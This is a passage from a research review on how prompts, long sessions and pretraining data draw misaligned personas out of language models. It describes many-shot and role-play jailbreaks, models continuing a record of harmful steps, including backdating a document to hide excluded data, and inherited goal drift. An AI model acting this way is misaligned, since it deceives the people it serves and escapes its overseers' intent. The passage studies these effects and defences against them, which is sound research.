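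Long sessions may have a different effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift during long coding sessions in models from ten organisations, measured against filler text, so length alone can't explain it. The drift was substantial in some of the 23 models and mainly affected their tone and how they described themselves. A single reminder largely restored their usual manner, but compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably do so.

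### Why an angel and a demon can be equally far away

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the model's position on the axis during each. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further an opening had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often the model answered harmfully, with absolute correlations of 0.39–0.52. Position therefore accounted for about 15–27% of the variation between openings in how often the model answered harmfully.

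Much of the remaining variation in harmful answers depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This is possible because the activations have thousands of dimensions, and a position on the Assistant Axis describes only one. Suppose there were only two dimensions, position on the axis and benevolence. An angel at (−3, 4) and a demon at (−3, −4) would then have the same position on the axis but opposite benevolence. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant's end of the axis. Further away, characters can be either benevolent or malevolent, so the average rate of harm rises even though many of the characters are harmless.

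Some of this structure seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of two base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the Assistant's end of the axis, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This is consistent with the persona selection model, in which the Assistant is a refined version of characters from pretraining.

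The experiment with roles is weaker evidence for selection because a system prompt assigned the role, so a model that answers harmfully as a demon may be following instructions, as the role-play objection holds. The drifting conversations assigned no role, but a model that agrees with a lonely or deluded user could have learned in post-training that agreement pleases people. A fairer test would put the 440 harmful questions at the end of the therapy-like conversations. If harmful answers rose as much as they did for assigned roles at the same position, the position would matter however the model reached it. If only agreement with the user rose, a learned tendency to please users would be the better explanation.

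### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to intervene. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value $\tau$ for the model's position on the axis and corrects any activation $h$ that falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1. If $\tau$ is 5 and the current position is 2, the formula adds $3v$ and moves the position to exactly 5. If the position is already 5 or more, nothing changes. The correction had to cover several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen and sixteen of 80 in Llama.

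With capping, models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks. Scores on four benchmarks (instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence) stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. In replays of the case studies, the capped models hedged about their own awareness and suggested that distressed users talk to other people.

The measured loss in performance is therefore small, but the four benchmarks leave out the tasks most likely to suffer, such as fiction and role-play, where users want the model to leave its usual character. The chosen minimum was also close to the average position of ordinary Assistant answers, so the method must alter many answers that had no problem. Lu and colleagues picked the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same tests, which tends to make the best setting look better than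 it is. Stronger settings did reduce the benchmark scores. About 40% of the harmful answers remained. All three were open models without active reasoning, and the method requires access to a model's internals.

### A record of harmful steps

An agent often continues work that another model or an earlier session began. For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which the record already contains three harmful steps. In one, a student has joined a chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan their revision. The model then chooses between two safe actions, such as telling the instructor, and two unsafe ones, one that continues the misconduct and one that makes it worse.

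Seventeen models responded to every scenario under two system prompts. The neutral prompt only asked for a choice, and the other added one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the record.

| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
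| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

For the first four models in the table, three harmful steps had an effect only when combined with the added sentence. The sentence alone had almost no effect. When the record contained only safe steps, no model chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that safety training concentrates on the current request, while models treat the record as a demonstration of how the agent behaves. But these four models ignored the same demonstration when the prompt was neutral. Obedience explains their results more simply. The system prompt demanded consistency, and after a record of harmful steps, the safe options violated that instruction. Obedience would also explain why smaller models in the same families changed less, if they follow such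 instructions less strictly.

Some choices went beyond what the instruction required. In a scenario about a student who had been discarding inconvenient survey data, nine models chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned. The student had already renamed variables for the same purpose, so this choice arguably continues the pattern in the record, though it might instead be a sign of a generally dishonest character.

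A useful control would be to request the harmful action directly, without the record of past actions. If the models refused that request but accepted the indirect version, the record would be affecting their behaviour beyond conveying what to do. Another control would be to attribute the record to a different agent that the model has just replaced, since a character inferred from another agent's actions should influence the model less.

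The neutral prompt gave Gemini no instruction to obey, so its 76% rate needs a separate explanation. Part of it came from the order of the options. When Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them, Gemini's rate fell to 47%, while the results under the consistency prompt barely changed for most of the five models tested. The remaining 47% could reflect continuation or selection. Rodríguez Salgado did not test the neutral prompt with a safe record, so it could also reflect a general readiness to choose such actions.

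The number of harmful steps needed to raise the rate of unsafe actions differed by model. Under the consistency prompt, one harmful step among three raised Gemini's rate from 4% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one harmful step and 98% with two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one and reached 76% with two. These thresholds are rough. With three harmful steps and the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions 91% of the time in the main experiment and about 70% in this one. Each figure is based on one answer per scenario, with reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it.

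Longer records can affect models without an instruction of this kind. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models ran a simulated stock-trading business and mostly kept to their assigned goal under direct pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often strayed too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy, which puts a developer's orders above other text, was a poor predictor of whether it would drift. This is evidence that obedience alone doesn't explain the effect.

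Continuation can also keep a model well behaved. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, found that agents under adversarial pressure could stick to their goal by matching their own first responses. They drifted more when the task required them to change course. To test whether a model is continuing a sequence of actions or adopting a character it infers from them, researchers could replace the weaker agent's record with a short third-person summary of the same decisions, which would leave no sequence to repeat.

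## What changes inside the model when it follows bad examples?

A model can produce the same text by repeating a pattern or by adopting a character, but the two may use different parts of the network. To tell them apart, researchers have traced how examples in a prompt change a model's internal activations before it answers.

### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

A transformer keeps a vector for every token in its context, and each layer adds something to these vectors. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer processes each token's vector separately. The attention heads add information from earlier tokens, using the same kind of weighted sum as in the regression networks. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

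Some attention heads copy earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat". The first head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for "sat" records "cat". At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, matches the current token to that record, puts most of its attention on "sat" and makes "sat" more probable. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. Some induction heads also match items that are similar but not identical, so they could copy the answer to a similar question.

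Other heads carry information about the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them in three steps, here for GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters:

1. They ran the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and averaged each head's output at the final token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the first step, and measured how much the right answer gained in probability.
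3. They added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect. This sum is the function vector.

Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network made the model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions that the model could answer with ten examples. Even when a prompt asked for a synonym, adding the vector for opposites made GPT-J give the opposite 53% of the time, up from 2%. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to trigger later computation rather than contain the answer.

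Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested what happens when a task vector conflicts with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples changed verbs to the past tense, but the inserted vector came from a prompt that changed them to "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector 77–78% of the time. All of these tasks had one-token answers, which makes them very different from adopting a harmful persona.

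Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, though for large models they had only correlational evidence. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the main function-vector heads intact reduced few-shot accuracy no more than disabling random heads did. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it substantially. The two studies disagree partly because Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, and induction heads do matter for that measure. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads early in training.

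If bad examples work mainly through function-vector heads, their effect could extend to requests unlike any in the prompt, whereas copying heads would mostly reproduce what the prompt already contains. A function vector is a natural candidate for the internal representation that Xie and colleagues' latent concept would need, but finding one is not evidence that the model learned the behaviour in pretraining. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that such vectors also emerge in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data, and conjectures that they are linear combinations of the demonstrations.

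### Wrong labels, layer by layer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the point in the network where wrong examples take effect. They gave eleven models, three of them instruction-tuned, up to 40 labelled examples from each of 14 text-classification datasets. The labels were either all correct or all wrong, with every item in a class given the same wrong label. With 40 examples, GPT-J was right 65.5% of the time after correct labels and 37.4% after wrong ones. Its errors increasingly matched the pattern of wrong labels in the examples, so they were not just random.

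Halawi and colleagues read out answers partway through the network using the "logit lens", which applies the model's final decoding step to the vector from an earlier layer. In the first half of GPT-J's 28 layers, accuracy was similar after correct and wrong examples. For all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, with accuracy improving with depth after correct examples and declining after wrong ones. They call the decline overthinking, because stopping early would have given a better answer. They then switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16.

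| Switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy, wrong examples | Accuracy, correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads evidently cause most of the drop in accuracy after wrong examples. The result is much weaker in other models. In the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off the late layers raised accuracy after wrong examples by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

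Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to "false induction heads". In a toy dataset, a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about beet. A false induction head attends to the labels of the other vegetables and makes "sport" more probable. The researchers chose the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. The accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones shrank by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets, and accuracy after correct examples fell only slightly. They had chosen the heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads' role must be fairly general. But when only half of the labels were wrong, the gap shrank by an average of 15%.

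These models are old and the tasks are simple. Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model has the right answer available but imitates the wrong one anyway, and later studies offer partial support. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined off-by-one addition, where every sum in the prompt is one too high. It argues that the model first does the ordinary task and then applies a second step inferred from the examples, and that it does the same with false labels. On this account, the model computes the false answer from the true one rather than just copying the examples. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) similarly suggests that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B keep the factual content when told to deceive and change the answer late in processing, although its probes cannot establish cause.

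However, a late change is not a reliable sign of imitation. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and found that answers flipped at the last layer even when the model was answering truthfully.

### Do current models still follow false examples?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 prompts in which several examples follow a false scientific rule. Hints in the text, such as a remark that the rule is someone's personal theory, imply that it does not apply to the final question. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real-world answer 49.6% of the time and the false rule's answer 40.4% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the false rule 81.9% of the time. Some of the false-rule answers may come from a reasonable misreading, since a question that follows several examples is usually meant to be answered in the same way.

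Larger Qwen3 base models were no better than smaller ones at answering correctly when the prompt contained a false rule. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on ordinary in-context tasks rose from 45% to 72%, but among answers that matched either the false rule or reality, the share that matched reality fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Removing the examples raised this share by about 30 points on average, and removing only the statement of the false rule raised it by about 8, so most of the effect came from the examples.

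Li and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and found the best candidates in its last three layers. Resetting 50 of these neurons to their values from a prompt without examples shifted the output towards the real-world answer more than resetting randomly chosen neurons did, but only slightly. This is weak evidence for a late mechanism, because they searched only the MLPs in the last third of the network. Halawi and colleagues had found that late MLPs mattered little in GPT-J, so the two studies don't identify the same mechanism.

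### Harmful examples as implicit fine-tuning

Mislabelled reviews are harmless, and the models whose internals Li and colleagues examined had no refusals to overcome. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined harmful demonstrations in two post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first recorded activations for separate harmful and harmless requests and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The two kinds of request occupied different regions of the plot. The researchers then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before one fixed harmful request and plotted the activations at its last token.

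With one demonstration, the request was in the harmful region, and the model refused it. With each increase it moved further towards the harmless region, and with 16 it was entirely inside. The evidence for this drift is a two-dimensional plot without reported distances. Crossing over is also not enough to make a model comply in general. Qwen's activations had crossed by 16 demonstrations, yet attacks with 32 succeeded only 22% of the time across a benchmark of harmful requests. (This plot is separate from the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, and nobody has checked whether the two movements coincide.)

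Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as temporary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. They build on *Learning without training*, which shows how to rewrite the effect of a context as a change in weights. Let $A(x)$ be the output of attention for a query $x$ alone, $A(C,x)$ its output with the context $C$ present, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. In the simplest case,

$$W A(C,x) = (W + \Delta W)\,A(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

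Suppose that $W$ and the attention output are single numbers, that $W = 4$, and that the context raises the attention output from 2 to 3. The result is $4 \times 3 = 12$, the same as a weight of 6 would give without the context, since $6 \times 2 = 12$.

This identity is exact, but it implies very little about learning because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. *Learning without training* notes that any series of weight changes amounts to gradient descent on some loss. The change $\Delta W$ also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to more realistic transformers but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

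To get from "a weight change" to "fine-tuning on harmful answers", Chen and colleagues need the change to follow the gradient of the loss on those answers. Their derivation assumes this at the start. It defines the new activation as the one that would result from a small gradient step on the $N$ demonstrations, then approximates the shift as

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i ,$$

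where $Z$ is the activation, $\theta$ the weights, $\eta$ the step size and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the loss on demonstration $i$. Because the sum is divided by $N$, a hundred similar demonstrations would move the request no further than one, unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. The formula therefore fails to predict the growing drift that it is meant to explain.

Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and compare the two shifts, which would be a direct check. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) found that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning created very different internal structures on an ordinary question-answering task. The order tests by Shen and colleagues are also evidence against a close match between the two.

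### One safe example at the end

Chen and colleagues based a defence, SafeEnd, on the fine-tuning interpretation. It adds one fixed demonstration of a refusal after the user's request. In many-shot attacks, SafeEnd reduced the share of answers that an automated classifier judged harmful from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama, from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen, from 10.2% to 4.5% in GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues label these as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they report the same rates without SafeEnd for Llama and Qwen at 64 and 256. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than one point, and refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

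The rate depended heavily on where the refusal appeared in the prompt. For Llama, it was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end.

The defence may well work, but probably not for the reason Chen and colleagues give. They describe the refusal as pulling the request's activations back to the harmful region. In these models, attention reads only earlier positions, so text placed after the request cannot change the request's activations. It can only affect what follows, including the start of the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model continues from the most recent example, which is now a refusal. Induction heads could do this by copying the refusal's opening words. Ending the prompt with a harmless question and answer of the same length would show whether the refusal matters or whether any interruption breaks the pattern.

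### A weight update or a changed belief?

The Bayesian accounts offer another interpretation of the drift, in which each harmful answer is evidence that the speaker is a character who complies, and the activations reflect the growing odds of that character. The two interpretations are hard to separate because, in their simplest forms, both add up one contribution per demonstration, so both predict that more harmful examples move the request further and that refusals move it back. Bigelow and colleagues found that adding a vector to the activations shifts the log-odds of a persona, so a steady drift could also reflect a change of belief. The weight-update identity also holds for any computation, including one that infers a character.

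Both simple sums also predict that one refusal protects less as harmful demonstrations accumulate. But SafeEnd kept the rate of harmful answers at about 4% or lower in four models, from 32 to 256 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal produces an unusually large gradient, but they did not measure it. Copying the latest example explains the result without assuming a large gradient.

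An experiment could separate the two interpretations by changing what the demonstrations are evidence of. Researchers would build a prompt from 8, 32 or 128 harmful demonstrations, a sentence attributing those answers to a different assistant that has since been withdrawn, and then the harmful request. The control prompt would replace the attribution with a sentence of the same length that contains no information about who wrote the answers.

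If the demonstrations work like fine-tuning steps, the sentence adds one more step without undoing the earlier ones. It should reduce the drift by roughly the same amount regardless of the number of demonstrations, and most of the drift should remain after 128. If the demonstrations work as evidence about the current speaker, the sentence makes nearly all of them irrelevant, and the drift should mostly disappear however many there are. The sentence might also act as a hint to refuse, so the researchers should repeat the test with a harmless habit that post-training has not taught the model to avoid, such as archaic spelling. If the drift persisted there too, they would still have to rule out plain copying by disabling the induction heads and measuring again.

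## What shows that the behaviour comes from pretraining?

A prompt that brings out harmful behaviour does not show where the model learned it. An assistant that turns abusive after forty abusive examples may be drawing on abusive text from pretraining, copying the examples, or repeating behaviour learned in post-training. The methods researchers have used to find the origin differ a lot in strength. Comparing base models with assistants yields only correlations. Tracing a behaviour to directions inside the network can show what the model uses to produce it. The only direct test of the origin is to change the pretraining data while keeping the rest of training the same.

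### Base models

Arora and colleagues found that long prompts elicited unsafe behaviour from both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which is consistent with the behaviour coming from pretraining. But the two versions might misbehave for different reasons. Some developers also now mix instruction data into pretraining, so a base model may have learned from more than ordinary human text.

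The prompts with harmless facts about Hitler are more informative. They contained none of the views the models later expressed, so those views must have come from the weights. OLMo 3 inferred the same identity during pretraining, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether it would also defend Hitler's politics.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

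Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used one to study GPT-4o models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code:

1. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, using activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It learned 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at any token.
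2. They applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and recorded which features had become more active on 44 test questions.
3. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original model with each of them. Ten features stood out for how strongly they produced misaligned answers.
4. They read the web pages and chats that activated these ten features most.

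The strongest feature responded to toxic speech from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. The toxic persona feature also responded strongly to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a character. This is the most direct link between this work and elicitation by context.

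Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. The grader gave only one number per answer, which is far too little information to describe a misaligned character. Wang and colleagues suggest that training could have this effect because the model already had a representation of such a character.

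The method is somewhat biased towards finding that the behaviour comes from pretraining, because an autoencoder trained on the base model can describe later changes only in terms of the base model's features and would miss anything post-training added. The steering results do not have this weakness. They show that a direction present in the base model is enough to produce misaligned answers in the assistant, though not that every misaligned answer depends on it.

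### From features to web pages

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. The harmful copies gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of unrelated questions. The researchers then subtracted each feature's average activation in the good copy from its average in the harmful copy, which removes changes due to the subject matter alone.

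They picked 25 to 39 of the features that changed most in each model, choosing those whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as manipulation or mockery. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used to steer the model. The strongest, in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tuned copy. The strongest feature in Qwen reached only 16%. Features chosen at random from the same pool had almost no effect.

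Vetter and colleagues then looked for the text that gave rise to these features. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they ranked a million web documents from an open corpus by how strongly each one activated a feature. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of coercion and control, and political blogs. Sarcasm features responded to mocking pages on all sorts of topics.

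If reading such pages makes a model misbehave, fine-tuning on them should cause misalignment. The researchers took the top 50,000 documents for each of three features, cleaned and filtered them, and kept 1,000. A language model wrote a matching user request for each. Models trained on these human-written texts gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. In runs with less than 10% incoherence, the misalignment rate never exceeded 0.9%. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, training on those raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had found that human-written vulnerable code and wrong maths solutions barely activated the toxic persona feature.

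This result rules out the simplest pretraining explanation, that exposure to villainous text is enough to make an assistant villainous, but it is compatible with a more modest one. A fan page about a villain is evidence of what villains are like, but it does not look like an assistant's answer, so it is weak evidence about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role and do not have to teach the persona itself. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reported a similar effect of framing in prompts.

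The synthetic answers may also work for reasons unrelated to villains. Synthetic pairs based on random web pages led to misalignment rates of about 4% in both Gemma models, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for pairs based on the selected pages. In Gemma 2, the format and machine-written phrasing therefore account for more of the effect than the content does. Separating the effect of format from that of phrasing would require questions and answers written by people.

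The experiment also does not establish where the features came from. A page can activate a feature without having taught it to the model, and fine-tuning on a thousand pages is a poor substitute for pretraining on millions. All four models had also been post-trained before the experiment. Gemma 3's strongest feature responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode, which the model could well have learned to recognise in safety training.

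### Traits that appear early

Saved versions of a model from different stages of pretraining avoid this last problem. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 such versions of OLMo 3 7B, looking for directions in the activations that correspond to four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait, the model wrote about a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite. A second model discarded incoherent or off-target texts. The trait's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, much as in Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis.

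Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions usable for steering a model's traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The direction for evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Adding the early directions to the finished assistant's activations made it express the traits more strongly. Post-training cannot have created directions that already existed, so this is better evidence of an early origin than a feature found in a finished assistant.

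The early directions only partly matched the final ones. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, compared with almost 0 for unrelated directions in so large a space. The result also replicated only in part. In Apertus 8B, directions for evil taken from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

A model needs a representation of cruelty just to follow a story about a cruel person. Researchers can find that representation early in training and force the assistant to act on it, but this does not establish that the assistant acts on it after a harmful prompt. To establish that, they would have to remove the representation while the model reads bad examples and check whether the misbehaviour disappears.

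### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One version used unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining set. For two more versions, they kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

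The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, for example, the model chooses whether to make a successor model loyal to the developers or to its own goals. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the rest. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned option when told that they were AI assistants.

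| Pretraining data | Scenarios used for synthetic documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text about AI therefore influences how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and only the effect of the good ones carried over to the held-back scenarios. The unfiltered corpus already contained plenty of text about hostile AIs, which may be why adding more made little difference.

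All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. But the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. So a behaviour's frequency in pretraining does not by itself predict how often the model will show it after post-training.

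The good examples evidently don't have to come early in base training to have an effect. Adding them only in the last 1% worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training compared with 13.2%. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained only one model per condition and could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

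### A persona from the first token

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described AI systems from the outside. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted comments in the desired assistant's voice into ordinary web documents. A language model used a written constitution to write first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training data. A special marker preceded each reflection, and the same marker later opened the assistant's turn in conversations.

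The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the reflections from the beginning, some only in mid-training, and some at both stages. One comparison model was trained without reflections, and another learned nothing from the harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. All received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

The model trained with reflections from the beginning chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without any, when tested on moral dilemmas about AI that training had not covered. Adding reflections only in mid-training brought no such improvement, and neither did filtering. The gain was only about 2 points in smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. These findings conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit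 from material added late in training. The two studies used different documents and tests, so it remains unclear how much timing matters.

Minder and colleagues also ran what is probably the cleanest test in this literature of where a behaviour comes from. They removed from the fine-tuning data every conversation that cited a given article of the constitution, so that the model could know the article only from pretraining. The assistant still cited such articles, on average 21% as often as it did after fine-tuning on the full data, while the model without reflections never cited them. An assistant can therefore display something it learned only in pretraining. However, this behaviour was harmless and had been trained in deliberately, and nobody has reported an equally clean test with a harmful behaviour.

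Whether a trait from pretraining reached the assistant depended on post-training. The advantage on the dilemmas carried over when the fine-tuning conversations had the same reflective style as the pretraining comments, but most of it was gone when they used the ordinary answers from the original datasets. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding, and it closely resembles what Vetter and colleagues proposed for villains.

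### Do the changes hold under a hostile prompt?

Most of these measurements are of default behaviour, which may be a poor guide to what a prompt can elicit. The drop from 45% to 9% in Tice and colleagues' base models is a change of about 2.1 in log-odds. If the new data lowered only the prior, and each bad example in a prompt added 1 to the log-odds, two or three more examples would cancel the drop. The main tests do not rule this out, because they used single questions with a neutral or benign system prompt.

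An older experiment by Gehman and colleagues is still one of the most direct. They further pretrained GPT-2 on toxic or non-toxic documents, which changed how it continued harmless openings. The training text they varied closely matched the behaviour they measured, but GPT-2 had no post-training, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would survive it.

Minder and colleagues tested their models with eight sets of jailbreaks, including role-play, persuasion and attacks that another model refined over several rounds. All the versions trained with reflections resisted these better than the two comparison models. Adding reflections only in mid-training protected the models at least as well as including them from the beginning.

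This robustness was fragile. When the researchers replaced the marker that opened the assistant's turn with the plain word "assistant", refusals broke down in every model, with the largest drop in the models with reflections. Their choices in the dilemmas barely changed. Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. That is possible, but choosing between two options in a dilemma is also a much easier test than resisting an attack. For comparison, they tested SafeLM, a model from an earlier project called safety pretraining that combined filtering, rewritten documents, examples of refusal and tags on harmful text. Fewer jailbreaks worked on SafeLM, but it refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models did.

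*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered biology text out of the pretraining data, removing knowledge rather than conduct. Its list of released models describes one strongly filtered version as more resistant to in-context attacks, but that version also had circuit-breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even if filtering explains the resistance, the result may not apply to insults or deceit, because a prompt can demonstrate an insult in a few lines but cannot easily supply years' worth of biology.

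The most important test here would give a growing number of bad demonstrations to models with different pretraining data but the same post-training. If the behaviour comes from pretraining, models pretrained on fewer examples of it should need more demonstrations to reach the same rate, or never reach it. None of these studies includes this test among its main results.

### Habits from post-training

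Post-training teaches a model to follow its context, which could produce misbehaviour even without a villain persona learned in pretraining. This probably happened with several models in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment. But post-training cannot explain why base models, which haven't been through it, continue buggy code or toxic sentences.

However, pretraining also teaches models to follow context. A model might learn from ordinary text to continue whatever pattern it sees, and then do the same with a long list of harmful answers. The ability to follow the pattern would then come from pretraining, but much of the bad behaviour would come from the prompt. Prompts made only of harmless facts can distinguish this from bad behaviour learned in pretraining, which experiments can hardly do when the prompt itself contains the misbehaviour.

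### Traits absorbed from later stories

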